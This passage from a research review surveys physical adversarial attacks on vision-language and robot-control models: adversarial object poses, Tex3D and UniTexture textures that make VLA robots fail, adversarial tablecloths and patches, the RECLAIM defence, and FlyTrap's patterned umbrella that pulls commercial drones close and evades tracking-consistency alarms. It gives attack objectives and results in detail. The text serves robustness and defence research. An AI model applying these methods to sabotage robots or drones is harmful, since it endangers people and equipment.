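On its own, this search tends to find pictures with distorted or floating objects. AdvDreamer therefore uses a reward model trained to score each picture for visual realism and physical plausibility. GPT-4o supplied the training scores, and volunteers corrected them. In each round, AdvDreamer selects the ten pictures that fool the encoder best, keeps the five most natural, and shifts its distribution of poses towards the poses in those five.

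With the reward, realism rose from 1.60 to 2.52 and plausibility from 1.39 to 2.57, as scored by GPT-4o from 0 to 4. The attack became slightly weaker, as the target model's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 54.0%. The reward model's scores match human scores only roughly. They were within one point of each other 67.8% of the time, while two sets of random scores on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time.

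OpenCLIP, an open image-and-text model, labelled 98.0% of the original photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 62.6% with the objects in random poses and to 18.0% at the centre of the region AdvDreamer found. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about images fell from 75.4% to 56.3% with random poses and to 50.3% with AdvDreamer's. About three quarters of GPT-4o's drop therefore occurred with random poses, without any search for harmful ones. Some of that drop may come from the image generation rather than the poses, since the randomly posed images went through the same steps.

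A comparison in the supplement to *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025) suggests that poor image quality isn't the main reason models are fooled. ViewFool's images scored lower for naturalness than AdvDreamer's but fooled GPT-4o 4.5% of the time, compared with 38.4% for AdvDreamer's. The comparison also shows how much models had improved since 2022. Two collections of real photographs that include unusual angles fooled GPT-4o in at most 2.0% of cases.

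### Copying the poses with real objects

Ruan and colleagues also recreated AdvDreamer's poses with 12 real objects and filmed them, producing 3,807 test frames without an image generator.

| Pictures | OpenCLIP, naming the object | LLaVA-1.5, multiple choice | LLaVA-1.5, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pose | 100% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Adversarial pose, generated | 0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Adversarial pose, filmed | 51.3% | 33.6% | 45.1% |

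The poses cause errors on real objects, though OpenCLIP recovered about half of its accuracy. Accuracy also varied widely between objects. OpenCLIP recognised the shoe in every frame and the laptop in 99.5%, but the fire truck in 1.0% and the water jug in none. LLaVA-1.5 never picked the jug from a list, yet it answered the yes-or-no question about it correctly in 99.5% of frames. Its errors therefore depend on the wording of the question as well as the pose. The team filmed no random poses for comparison, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the search from that of an unusual angle.

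### MM3DTBench

The team combined generated and filmed pictures into a benchmark of 215 images, MM3DTBench. Each image comes with a multiple-choice question that has four options and an open question about the same object. These are some of the scores for the 13 models tested:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| CogVLM | 60.0% | 40.0% |
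| InternVL | 46.1% | 49.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 49.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3 | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| LRV-Instruction | 23.7% | 13.0% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. A score of 69% is hard to judge because *Advdreamer Unveils* gives no human score and no score for the same objects in ordinary poses. The setting can also mislead a model. For example, one sample question is about a washing machine "on the right side of the table", and the wrong answers include a microwave and an oven.

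All 13 models date from 2023 and 2024, and Ruan and colleagues were still presenting these results in October 2025. No scores for later generations appear to have been published, so MM3DTBench provides little evidence about the models in use at the end of 2026. *RoboStressBench*, a newer benchmark by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), includes viewpoint as one of four kinds of physical difficulty.

Research on related skills suggests that newer models still have trouble with 3D. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), which mainly used GPT-5.2, reports that frontier models often fail to match simple block shapes after a rotation. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that people scored 16 to 27 percentage points higher than the best models on two tasks that involve relating different views. However, these are reasoning puzzles, and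 a model that fails them could still recognise a bus from behind.

### Training on the bad views

Part of the ViewFool team soon turned the attack into a defence. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, proposed viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). With $W$ for the classifier's weights and $i$ for the object, VIAT solves

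$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p(v_i)} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{p(v_i)}\big[L(f_W(R(v_i)), y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p(v_i)) \Big)$$

The inner part is ViewFool's search, and the outer part trains the classifier to give the right label on the views it finds.

ViewFool is too slow for adversarial training. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), an extended version of the work, reports that ViewFool takes 8 hours per object on one graphics processor. At that rate, a single pass over VIAT's 900 training objects would take 7,200 hours. A faster NeRF and a new search called GMVFool cut the time to 3 minutes per object, or 45 hours per pass. GMVFool also searches for up to 15 separate regions per object, because a classifier trained on one region may still fail in the others.

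VIAT saves more time by updating the search for only one object per category in each round of training. Half the time, it also trains on adversarial viewpoints found for another object in the same category. This works because similar objects tend to have similar adversarial viewpoints, as the team found with sofas.

The researchers tested VIAT on objects it had not been trained on. Accuracy under attack is for views found by GMVFool against each classifier:

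| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, under attack | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT barely reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. Its main drawbacks are the computing time it takes and the need for 3D objects in every category. The training set covers only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

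The gains were far smaller on real photographs. On video frames of five kinds of everyday object, VIAT improved ResNet-50's accuracy by between 0.5 and 5.5 percentage points. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs with unusual angles and backgrounds, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. These pictures weren't chosen to be worst cases, so there was less to gain. The models trained with VIAT may also have learned partly to recognise synthetic objects.

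ViT-B/16's accuracy on the team's larger benchmark, ImageNet-V+, rose from 11.8% to 75.5%. This gain probably also overstates the benefit, because the benchmark's 1,000 objects come from the same collection as the training objects and apparently include them.

Ruan and colleagues also calculated how far the camera can move before a classifier's label might change. They average the classifier's answers over many slightly different views, and can then prove that the resulting label won't change within a certain radius. VIAT increased ResNet-50's average radius from 0.105 to 0.150. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to a turn of at most 18° around one axis and less around the others. Calculating the radius requires a 3D model of the object, so the method can compare classifiers in advance but can't be used when a classifier has only one photo of a new object.

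*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applied the same approach to vision-language models. It retrained a small part of each of three OpenCLIP models, which raised their accuracy on ImageNet-V+ by about 17 to 22 percentage points, to between 59.5% and 69.8%, without a notable loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Attacks or ordinary mistakes

ImageNet consists of photographs people chose to take, and they rarely photograph a bus from underneath. The errors ViewFool finds could therefore come from gaps in the training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, ruled out that explanation in their own experiment. They rendered half a million training images of objects in 11 categories, with camera positions and lights spread evenly over the whole range. Their method, CMA-Search, then started from new images that a classifier labelled correctly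 and searched nearby for errors without leaving that range.

ResNet18 made an error near 71% of the images, after camera movements that averaged only 1.83% of the camera's range. Three transformers failed near about 85% of images after even smaller movements. Changing only the lights caused ResNet18 errors on 42% of images. The errors were scattered over all camera positions, with no clear cluster.

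However, the classifiers were already weak. ResNet18 labelled only 75% of new images correctly and the basic transformer 58%, partly because every object had the same plain material, which left no colour or texture cues. When a classifier gets a quarter of all views wrong, it is not surprising that a misclassified view is often nearby.

Madan and colleagues argue that such mistakes already occur among ordinary images, without a malicious agent. Other results support the view that the models haven't learned to generalise to normal variety. Random views fooled ResNet-50 more than half the time in the ViewFool test, and training ViT-B/16 with added random views gave about 70% of the improvement that VIAT did. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision-language models also struggle with everyday changes in position,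 size, orientation and surroundings.

However, an attacker who searches for adversarial viewpoints can cause errors much more often and knows where they occur. ViewFool finds regions of viewpoints wide enough for a person to film by hand. The views it found for ResNet-50 also transferred to nine other classifiers, fooling them between 60% and 90% of the time. Someone who decides how to park a vehicle or lean a sign against a wall could use these views without leaving evidence of tampering.

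Both readings are correct, but they require different tests. To assess the risk of accidents, the error rate over views that a camera is likely to capture matters most, and random views are a reasonable start. The worst region matters when the concern is an attacker, and it can be bad even if the average is good. More varied training data should help in both cases but may not remove every error. In a simplified experiment with lists of numbers instead of images, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of the errors they had found to 100,000 training examples, and CMA-Search still succeeded every time.

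The attacker's main limitation is that a bad pose, unlike an adversarial texture, fools the model only from some camera positions. A fixed camera may stay in one of those positions, but a car driving past will usually leave them, and a robot could deliberately move to a better view.

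## Adversarial textures on objects handled by robots

A robot can move its camera away from a bad view, but its movements also determine which images it gets next. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the black bowl", and outputs a small gripper movement. The robot makes that movement, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps. A good model can correct one wrong movement in the next few steps, so an attacker needs a pattern that keeps causing errors while the arm reaches for the object, grasps it and carries it.

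*Tex3D*, from April 2026, puts the pattern on the object the robot handles. The researchers attacked the VLA models OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT (a more efficient version), $\pi_0$ and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$. Most of their tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

### A second renderer supplies the gradient

As with the turtle, the attacker has to convert a gradient over the image's pixels into one over the object's surface colours. LIBERO runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine that takes a movement and returns an image but provides no gradient for that image. The attacker therefore can't calculate how a pixel would change if one spot on the bowl were slightly redder.

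Tex3D keeps MuJoCo for the physics and the background and renders the target object in Nvdiffrast, a differentiable renderer. It then combines the two images with a mask, as PAV-Camou does for cars. But a bowl in a gripper keeps moving, so Tex3D has to realign the renderers at every step by copying the object's pose, the camera's position and lens settings, and the lighting from MuJoCo.

The full attack, with both lighting and geometry matched, made OpenVLA fail 88.1% of its tasks, compared with 76.8% without matched lighting and 65.8% without matched geometry. With unaltered objects, the combined images changed OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the second renderer alone does little harm. Rendering the whole scene in Nvdiffrast was slightly less effective and took 24.8 seconds per optimisation step instead of 7.2.

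### The objective and the grasp

For every step $t$ and sampled viewpoint $m$, the program works out the movement $a^*_{t,m}$ that the model would make if the object were unaltered. It then looks for colours that push the model's movements as far from these as possible:

$$\max_{c} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \cdot \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\lVert \pi(O_{t,m}(c),\, l) - a^*_{t,m} \big\rVert_2$$

$O_{t,m}(c)$ is the combined picture when the object has surface colours $c$. $\pi$ is the VLA model, $l$ the instruction, $M$ the number of viewpoints and $w_t$ the weight of step $t$. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses a wrong movement for each step and minimises the distance to it instead. Tex3D also uses expectation over transformation (EOT), with random changes in pose, distance, brightness, contrast and blur.

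The weights are there because an error during the grasp is more likely to ruin the task than one while the arm is still far away. Tex3D estimates which steps are critical from the images alone. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers $f_t$, and the program measures how fast the list changes and how abruptly that speed changes:

$$v_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_{t+1} - f_{t-1} \rVert_2, \qquad \alpha_t = \lvert v_t - v_{t-1} \rvert$$

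It rescales both values to run from 0 to 1 over the whole task and takes the larger as the score $s_t$. The weight $w_t$ is proportional to $e^{s_t/\tau}$, where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the attack on fewer steps. In one example, the reported weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 as the arm reached for the object, 0.90 at the grasp, 0.32 during the transfer and 0.20 as the robot put the object down. The weighting raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 88.1%, from 82.1% with equal weights for all steps.

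Tex3D also limits how detailed the pattern can be. It chooses one colour for each vertex of the object's mesh and blends them across each triangle, rather than choosing every pixel of a surface map. This leaves far fewer values to optimise and rules out fine speckle, which tends to depend on quirks of the one model under attack. Vertex colours raised the failure rate from 82.9% to 88.1% on OpenVLA and from 58.3% to 69.3% on $\pi_{0.5}$.

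### Results in simulation

These are the average failure rates over the four groups of tasks:

| Model | Unaltered object | Random noise on object | Tex3D, untargeted | Tex3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 79.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 71.2% |

The targeted attack caused slightly more failures on every model, perhaps because errors towards one wrong place add up, while errors that keep changing direction partly cancel out.

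An unusual-looking object might confuse a robot even without an optimised pattern, so the researchers also tested plain colours and noise. Painting the object green, red, yellow or blue raised OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial tasks from 15.6% to between 18.8% and 24.4%, while Tex3D raised it to 95.8%. Across all the colour and noise tests on OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, the failure rate rose by at most 9 percentage points.

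The textures transferred best between related models. Depending on the group of tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed 49% to 58% of the time with textures made for $\pi_0$ and 28% to 37% of the time with textures made for OpenVLA.

Tex3D's naturalness setting lets each colour value change by up to 64 levels out of 255 but penalises differences from the original object. This weakened the attack slightly, but failure rates still rose sharply on all four groups of tasks. The attack also remained strong under a stricter limit of 16 levels without the penalty. *Tex3D* calls the changes under both settings nearly imperceptible and reports that its textures have lower LPIPS scores than flat patches, meaning they look more like the original by that measure. But LPIPS barely agreed with human ratings of adversarial vehicles, so the lower scores are weak evidence that a person would overlook the texture.

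### Printed objects and four simple filters

For the physical test, the team 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial objects and had a Franka Emika Panda arm pick them up and place them, using images from a single camera. Each task had 100 trials. The researchers moved the objects by varying amounts, which gave a range of failure rates for each attack:

| Attack | Failure rate on the real robot |
|---|---|
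| Flat patch | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch optimised with EOT | 49.8–56.6% |
| Tex3D texture | 66.8–67.6% |

The fairest comparison is with the patch that used EOT, because the texture used it too. The texture's lead over that patch was between 10 and 18 percentage points.

Neither the published results for these trials nor the project's website gives a failure rate for the same arm handling ordinary objects, so it is unclear how many of the failures the texture caused. If the arm failed 20% of the time with ordinary objects, for example, the texture would have added about 47 percentage points. The comparison between textures and patches doesn't depend on this rate.

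*Tex3D* also tested four defences in simulation: JPEG compression, added noise, median blur and reduced bit depth (fewer distinct colour levels). The failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%. All four are simple image filters that mainly disturb fine detail, and a texture blended from vertex colours has little fine detail. *Tex3D* did not test learned defences (such as a trained patch finder), certified defences or defences adapted to this attack. The results are therefore little evidence of how the texture would fare against the stronger defences that researchers have tried on clothing, or against *CertVLA* (2026), a certified defence for VLA models that appeared four months later.

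### One texture for ten tasks

According to Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, Tex3D optimises a separate texture for each task. An attacker who repaints a plate usually can't know what someone will later tell the robot to do with it. UniTexture therefore optimises one texture over a whole group of ten tasks:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{frame}} \Big[ L\big(F(\tilde{I}(\theta),\, l),\; a^*\big) \Big]$$

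$\theta$ is the texture, $\tilde{I}(\theta)$ is a frame from a task demonstration with the repainted object drawn in, and $F$ is the VLA model. The loss $L$ is small when the model's movement is close to the attacker's target $a^*$, which was an upward movement in the main tests. OpenVLA builds a movement from a fixed list of values, so its loss is based on the probability of the value for "up". $\pi_{0.5}$ gradually turns random noise into a short sequence of movements, and the attack steers the vertical part of that process.

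Dai and colleagues made separate textures for a plate and a bowl and tested them on the Spatial and Goal tasks, with 100 attempts per setting. The average success rate fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. The table breaks this down by model and adds two controls:

| Object's surface | OpenVLA: success | $\pi_{0.5}$: success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82.0% | 98.0% |
| Original texture, drawn by the attack's renderer | 78.0% | 97.5% |
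| Random noise texture | 65.5% | 96.8% |
| UniTexture | 41.3% | 55.5% |

The noise control had almost no effect on $\pi_{0.5}$ but a considerable one on OpenVLA. With the bowl in the Spatial tasks, noise lowered OpenVLA's success from 77% to 53%, nearly half the drop caused by UniTexture, which lowered it to 25%. Noise had much less effect in Tex3D's tests, possibly because Tex3D added it to the existing texture, while UniTexture's control replaced the texture.

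Making a robot fail is also easier than controlling its movements. The textures for $\pi_{0.5}$ pushed its movements upwards on average in every setting. But the bowl texture that disrupted OpenVLA most in the Spatial tasks pushed its movements slightly downwards, the opposite of the target. Despite the upward push, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed 77% of the Goal tasks with the adversarial plate, presumably because it corrected its course as it went.

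The success rate depended heavily on the direction of the push. On the Spatial tasks with the plate, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 33% of the time when the target was "up" and 91% when it was "down". A gripper usually has to move down to reach an object, so a downward push often moves it in the direction the task requires. Targets to the sides, or towards and away from the camera, gave success rates between 38% and 68%.

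Transfer worked in only one direction. Textures made for $\pi_{0.5}$ reduced OpenVLA's success to between 26% and 61%, but those made for OpenVLA left $\pi_{0.5}$ at 92% or above. This result is weaker than Tex3D's for the same two models. UniTexture's textures had to work across ten tasks and weren't limited to vertex colours, and either difference could explain the gap. Dai and colleagues worked only in simulation and tested no defences.

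### A camera on the wrist

Many robots carry a camera on the wrist, so the view changes whenever the arm moves. If an attack pushes the arm in a random direction, the adversarial object may leave the camera's view, and the robot can then recover. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) addressed this with an attack that makes the robot move towards the adversarial object.

Their robot had to reach a can of tomato soup, and the adversarial object was a mustard bottle standing nearby. The controller was a small neural network trained for this one task, not a VLA model. For each movement, the attack minimises

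$$L_{\text{pose}} = 1 - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert} + \lambda \, \lVert p_{\text{adv}} - p_{\text{next}} \rVert_2$$

Here $v$ is the direction the gripper would point after the movement, and $u$ is the direction from the gripper to the bottle. The fraction is 1 when the two directions match. The last term is the distance between the bottle's position $p_{\text{adv}}$ and the gripper's next position $p_{\text{next}}$. A further term makes the network's output depend more on the bottle and less on the can. With this targeted loss, the robot failed to reach the can in 81.8% of simulated attempts. When the loss rewarded any deviation from normal behaviour, the robot failed in only 15.2%.

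Lee and colleagues compared the bottle with a flat patch optimised in the same environment with the same loss. The table shows how often the robot went to the adversarial object for each starting camera angle. At 0° the camera faces the patch directly.

| Viewing angle | Flat patch | 3D object |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 64.0% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% |

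This comparison isolates the effect of shape better than the one in Tex3D, which compared its texture with an existing patch attack. The patch was almost as effective as the bottle when viewed from straight ahead, but it lost most of its effect at steep angles, while the bottle lost much less.

The viewing distance also changes as the arm approaches. Lee and colleagues began the optimisation with distant views, which show only broad shapes, and moved gradually to close ones, which added fine detail. With this schedule, the robot went to the bottle in 80.4% of attempts, compared with 73.7% when the distances were mixed from the start and 67.0% when the order was reversed. In the reversed order, the later distant views blurred the detail the optimiser had already found.

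They then printed patterns on a cube and a cylinder and tested them on a Fetch robot in two settings, with 30 trials for each combination. The robot went to the adversarial object in 50.0% to 73.3% of trials. These trials also lack a clean failure rate, but that matters less here because an arm that fails for ordinary reasons would rarely end up at one particular wrong object. The rate dropped to between 36.7% and 43.3% when other things hid 40% to 70% of the object.

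### Objectives for a whole task

Tex3D weights the steps of a task, but its objective still adds up errors in individual frames. A large total error doesn't guarantee that the robot fails, as $\pi_{0.5}$'s corrections show. An attack also changes where the arm goes, so the frames used to design a texture may not resemble the ones the robot later encounters.

Relying on recorded frames is a particular problem for attackers who want the robot to carry out a different task. Suppose the attacker wants a cup in the bin instead of on the tray, and has worked out the right movement for every frame of a recorded attempt. If the attack takes the arm 10 centimetres off the recorded path, those movements may no longer lead to the bin. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) recalculate the target movements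 for the positions the robot reaches under attack. They report that this improves existing targeted attacks on several models. Lee and colleagues similarly run the robot for ten steps with the current texture and optimise on the resulting views. UniTexture takes its frames from normal demonstrations, but its target is "up" wherever the arm is.

Other attacks score the outcome of the task more directly. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) optimises a pattern for a sphere with several losses. It gives the most weight to task failure and less to deviations in the path and in single movements. *DMT-Attack* (2026) generates textures for ordinary objects such as tablecloths with a diffusion model, tests them in simulated tasks and uses the results to guide the search. Its success rate on OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$ was 57.9%, compared with 44.7% for UPA-RFAS, a flat-patch attack.

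### Patterns underneath the object

With an adversarial tablecloth, the attacker doesn't need to repaint the objects or know which ones the robot will handle. *RefCloth* (2026) optimises a single cloth on OpenVLA-OFT and leaves it in place for every task. The attack transferred to $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, whose success rates were 62.5 and 43.75 percentage points lower than with an ordinary cloth.

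Even a flat patch can be effective if it lies in the right place. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a 25-centimetre square patch under the object the robot has to pick up. They optimised two versions on FastWAM, a model that also predicts how the scene will develop, and tested them unchanged on four other models. The patches lowered the success rate of $\pi_0$ from 93.0% to 24.3% and 26.0%, while a random pattern in the same place lowered it only to 76.3%. When the optimised patches lay elsewhere on the table, $\pi_0$ succeeded in 50.0% to 82.5% of attempts.

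The attacker can choose which object the robot fails to handle. In six tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second object. The robots completed at most 3.3% of the tasks, but in about 90% of the failures they had already handled the first object correctly. Flat patches are therefore not always the weaker option. Steep angles and rotation weakened the ones that did badly in the other tests, whereas a patch on a table stays still and faces up towards the cameras.

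### Using the robot's attention to find patches

A VLA model's image encoder divides the picture into small squares and calculates how much weight, or attention, to give each one. Adversarial patches often draw attention away from the arm and the objects it needs. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use this as the basis for a defence that needs no extra training and no second model. It works in three stages:

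1. It looks for areas that receive steady attention over time. The arm and gripper also attract attention, so it uses the robot's joint positions to work out where they are in the picture and discounts those areas.
2. It tries several edits on each suspicious area, such as greying it out, blurring it or filling it in from its surroundings, and runs the VLA model on each edited picture.
3. It keeps the best edit for up to 20 steps, checks that it still suits the scene, and then compares it with new candidates.

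Each edit gets the score

$$J = \frac{m_0 - m}{m_0} + \lambda \, \frac{\Delta H}{s + \lvert \Delta H \rvert}$$

where $m_0$ and $m$ are the shares of attention on the area before and after the edit, and $\Delta H$ is how much the edit reduces the model's uncertainty about its next movement. The constant $s$ sets the scale for that reduction. If an area received 30% of the attention before the edit and 6% after it, the first term is 0.8. The second can never exceed $\lambda$, which is 0.3, so attention counts for more. An edit also has to leave the attention on the rest of the picture similar to what a different kind of edit produces.

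Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA with patches from four published attacks, and with a harmless grey square:

| Input | Success without defence | Success with RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Grey square | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| UADA patch | 0.0% | 52.9% |
| EDPA patch | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| UPA-RFAS patch | 0.0% | 54.6% |
| UPA patch | 8.8% | 38.3% |

This is a large recovery. PAD, an earlier patch remover, reached only 40.8% against UADA. However, success on the Long tasks with unaltered pictures fell from 50% to 30%, a drop obscured by the average. RECLAIM was much less useful on another VLA model, NORA, where it raised success against UADA only from 37.1% to 40.1%. The average decision took 0.55 seconds, about twice as long as without the defence, but a full search for patches took almost 6 seconds, which is a long pause for a moving robot.

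RECLAIM has not been shown to work on adversarial objects. The test used only square patches of 50 by 50 pixels, pasted over the background at a fixed position in simulated images. The patches came from existing attacks that hadn't been adapted to the defence.

RECLAIM is likely to have more trouble with textures. A robot that has to pick up a bowl should pay attention to the bowl, so strong attention there isn't evidence of an attack. If RECLAIM did select the bowl, greying it out or filling it in could hide the object the robot needs, much as removing an adversarial outfit can remove the person. RECLAIM might do better against a decoy like the mustard bottle, because the robot can complete its task without seeing the bottle clearly.

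*Detect and Suppress* (2026) works on the model's latent features instead of the image. It identifies a feature that indicates a patch and suppresses it only when a separate detector flags an attack. This helped OpenVLA-style robot control against intermittent UADA patches, but suppressing the feature all the time did substantial harm. A painted bowl stays adversarial for the whole task, so a detector that recognised it correctly could keep the suppression on almost continuously.

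## Attacks on drones, road-sign readers and cameras on sale

Most of the attacks described so far target open models that the attacker can run and examine. Finished products are harder to attack. Their makers keep the models secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer, and the models run alongside other software that may track objects, remember them or steer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published tests of printed patterns against commercial drones and cars, and the results varied widely between products.

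### How a drone follows a person

Many camera drones can follow a person at a steady distance. The user selects the person on a screen, and the drone stores that part of the picture as a template. In each new frame, a tracking model finds the area that best matches the template, draws a box around it and gives a confidence score. A controller then turns the drone to keep the box centred and flies it forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size.

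The controller uses the box's size as a proxy for distance. An object of size $s$ at distance $d$ appears $fs/d$ pixels long, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. When the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone flies forward to catch up. The drone also flies forward if something else shrinks the box while the person stands still.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with a patterned umbrella. The person being followed opens it and points it at the drone, and the tracker draws its box around a small part of the umbrella. The drone then approaches until that part looks as large as the whole person did at the start:

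$$\frac{f\, r\, s_u}{d} = \frac{f\, s_h}{d_0} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = r\,\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,d_0$$

Here $d_0$ is the original distance, $s_h$ the size of the person, $s_u$ the size of the umbrella, and $r$ the share of the umbrella's width that the box covers. If the umbrella is two thirds of the person's size and the box covers half its width, a drone that was following from 12 metres stops at 4 metres.

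Xie and colleagues slightly overstate this effect when they write, in discussing their test scores, that a box with half the umbrella's area can halve the distance. Such a box is still 71% as wide as the umbrella, so if the umbrella and the person are the same size, the formula reduces the distance by less than a third.

### Keeping the box shrinking

If $r$ stays the same, the drone stops partway. It comes within reach only if the box covers a shrinking share of the umbrella during the approach. The team therefore simulated the approach, rendering the umbrella at a series of decreasing distances and optimising one pattern for all of them. A nearby camera can make out finer detail, and the tracker locked onto smaller parts of the pattern as the camera came closer. With patterns optimised without the simulated approach, the tracker stayed on one fixed area.

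The researchers first tested the printed umbrellas with trackers they had full access to. For safety, an operator carried the drone instead of flying it, moving forward until the box regained its original size. They repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. On both trackers tested, patterns optimised with the simulated approach brought the drone within half a metre every time, while patterns optimised without it never did. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres, but some of the starting points were already closer than that. A drone carried by hand also follows the control rule perfectly, without wind, momentum or built-in safety checks.

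The team used recorded video to compare the patterns with a simpler method, an umbrella showing a photograph of the person being followed. The score is the average success rate over a range of limits on box size and confidence. The photograph scored 36.0%, the pattern without the simulated approach 33.9%, and the pattern with it 53.6%. When the person and the place were both absent from its training videos, the optimised pattern scored 34.0%, compared with 12.6% for a photograph of somebody else.

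### Flights with three commercial drones

The team then flew three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, ten times each. It measured success at three distances: 9 metres for catching the drone with a net gun, 6 metres for a known attack that projects light at drone cameras, and 0.5 metres for a crash, since a person could then hit the drone with the umbrella.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
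|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | (already closer) | (already closer) | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | (already closer) | (already closer) | 80% |

Measured results on finished products, such as these, are rare in this field. A recording of the Mini 4 Pro's control screen also supports the explanation. It shows the drone's own tracking box jump to a small part of the umbrella, and the drone then flies forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5. In a separate demonstration, the researchers caught the drone with a net.

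With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. The two drones that crashed usually follow their target at about 2 metres, so the umbrella had to pull them only a metre and a half closer. Xie and colleagues suspect that these lighter models lack some of the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracker's output and fly forward at high speed when the bounding box shrinks.

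Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern was made for a tracker called MixFormer, without the simulated approach, and looks roughly like a standing person. This fits the transfer tests on recorded video, where patterns made without the simulated approach scored 13.1% on trackers they weren't made for, and patterns made with it scored 4.0%. The pattern that worked on the drones scored highest, at 18.2%. The simulated approach, which produced every close approach in the white-box tests, therefore seems to make a pattern too specific to one model.

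Because the pattern has a human shape, it is also unclear how much the optimisation contributed. On MixFormer itself, this kind of pattern did slightly worse than a photograph of the person (42.0% against 46.3%). The reported flights did not include an umbrella with an ordinary picture of a person, which might also have fooled the commercial drones.

In a survey of 200 people, 78.6% said that an umbrella on a dry day would not seem abnormal, and 5.9% found this pattern suspicious.

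### Alarms for inconsistent tracking

Like the turtle, the umbrella is a real object, so it passes any test of 3D consistency. Some defences instead check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other and over time. For example, a box around a person should be tall and narrow, and should not suddenly shrink to a tenth of its size.

Xie and colleagues designed a second version of the attack to pass such checks. The false box keeps the proportions of a standing person and shrinks gradually, as if the person were walking away. If a defence uses additional models, the optimisation targets them too, so that their outputs agree with the tracker's.

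The team tried this version on two defences using recorded video. PercepGuard looks at the shape and movement of the box over ten frames and raises an alarm if they don't suggest a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate detector, and also checks the person's estimated pose. The table shows how often each raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers:

| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
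|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | not given | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap, first version | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap, consistent version | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The attack clearly bypassed PercepGuard. VOGUES raised an alarm more than half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella. An operator who had to tolerate umbrellas therefore could not act on its alarms. A third defence, VisionGuard, looks for unexpected changes in the drone's own movement. It raised no alarm in a simulated flight at any of the settings tried, probably because a drone that approaches smoothly moves much as it would when following someone.

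The consistent version changed the attack's score by between -10.2 and +15.5 percentage points, depending on the tracker and the defence. The team did not test that version on the commercial drones, so the flights don't show that one umbrella can both transfer to a product and evade these alarms.

### Four cars and two road signs

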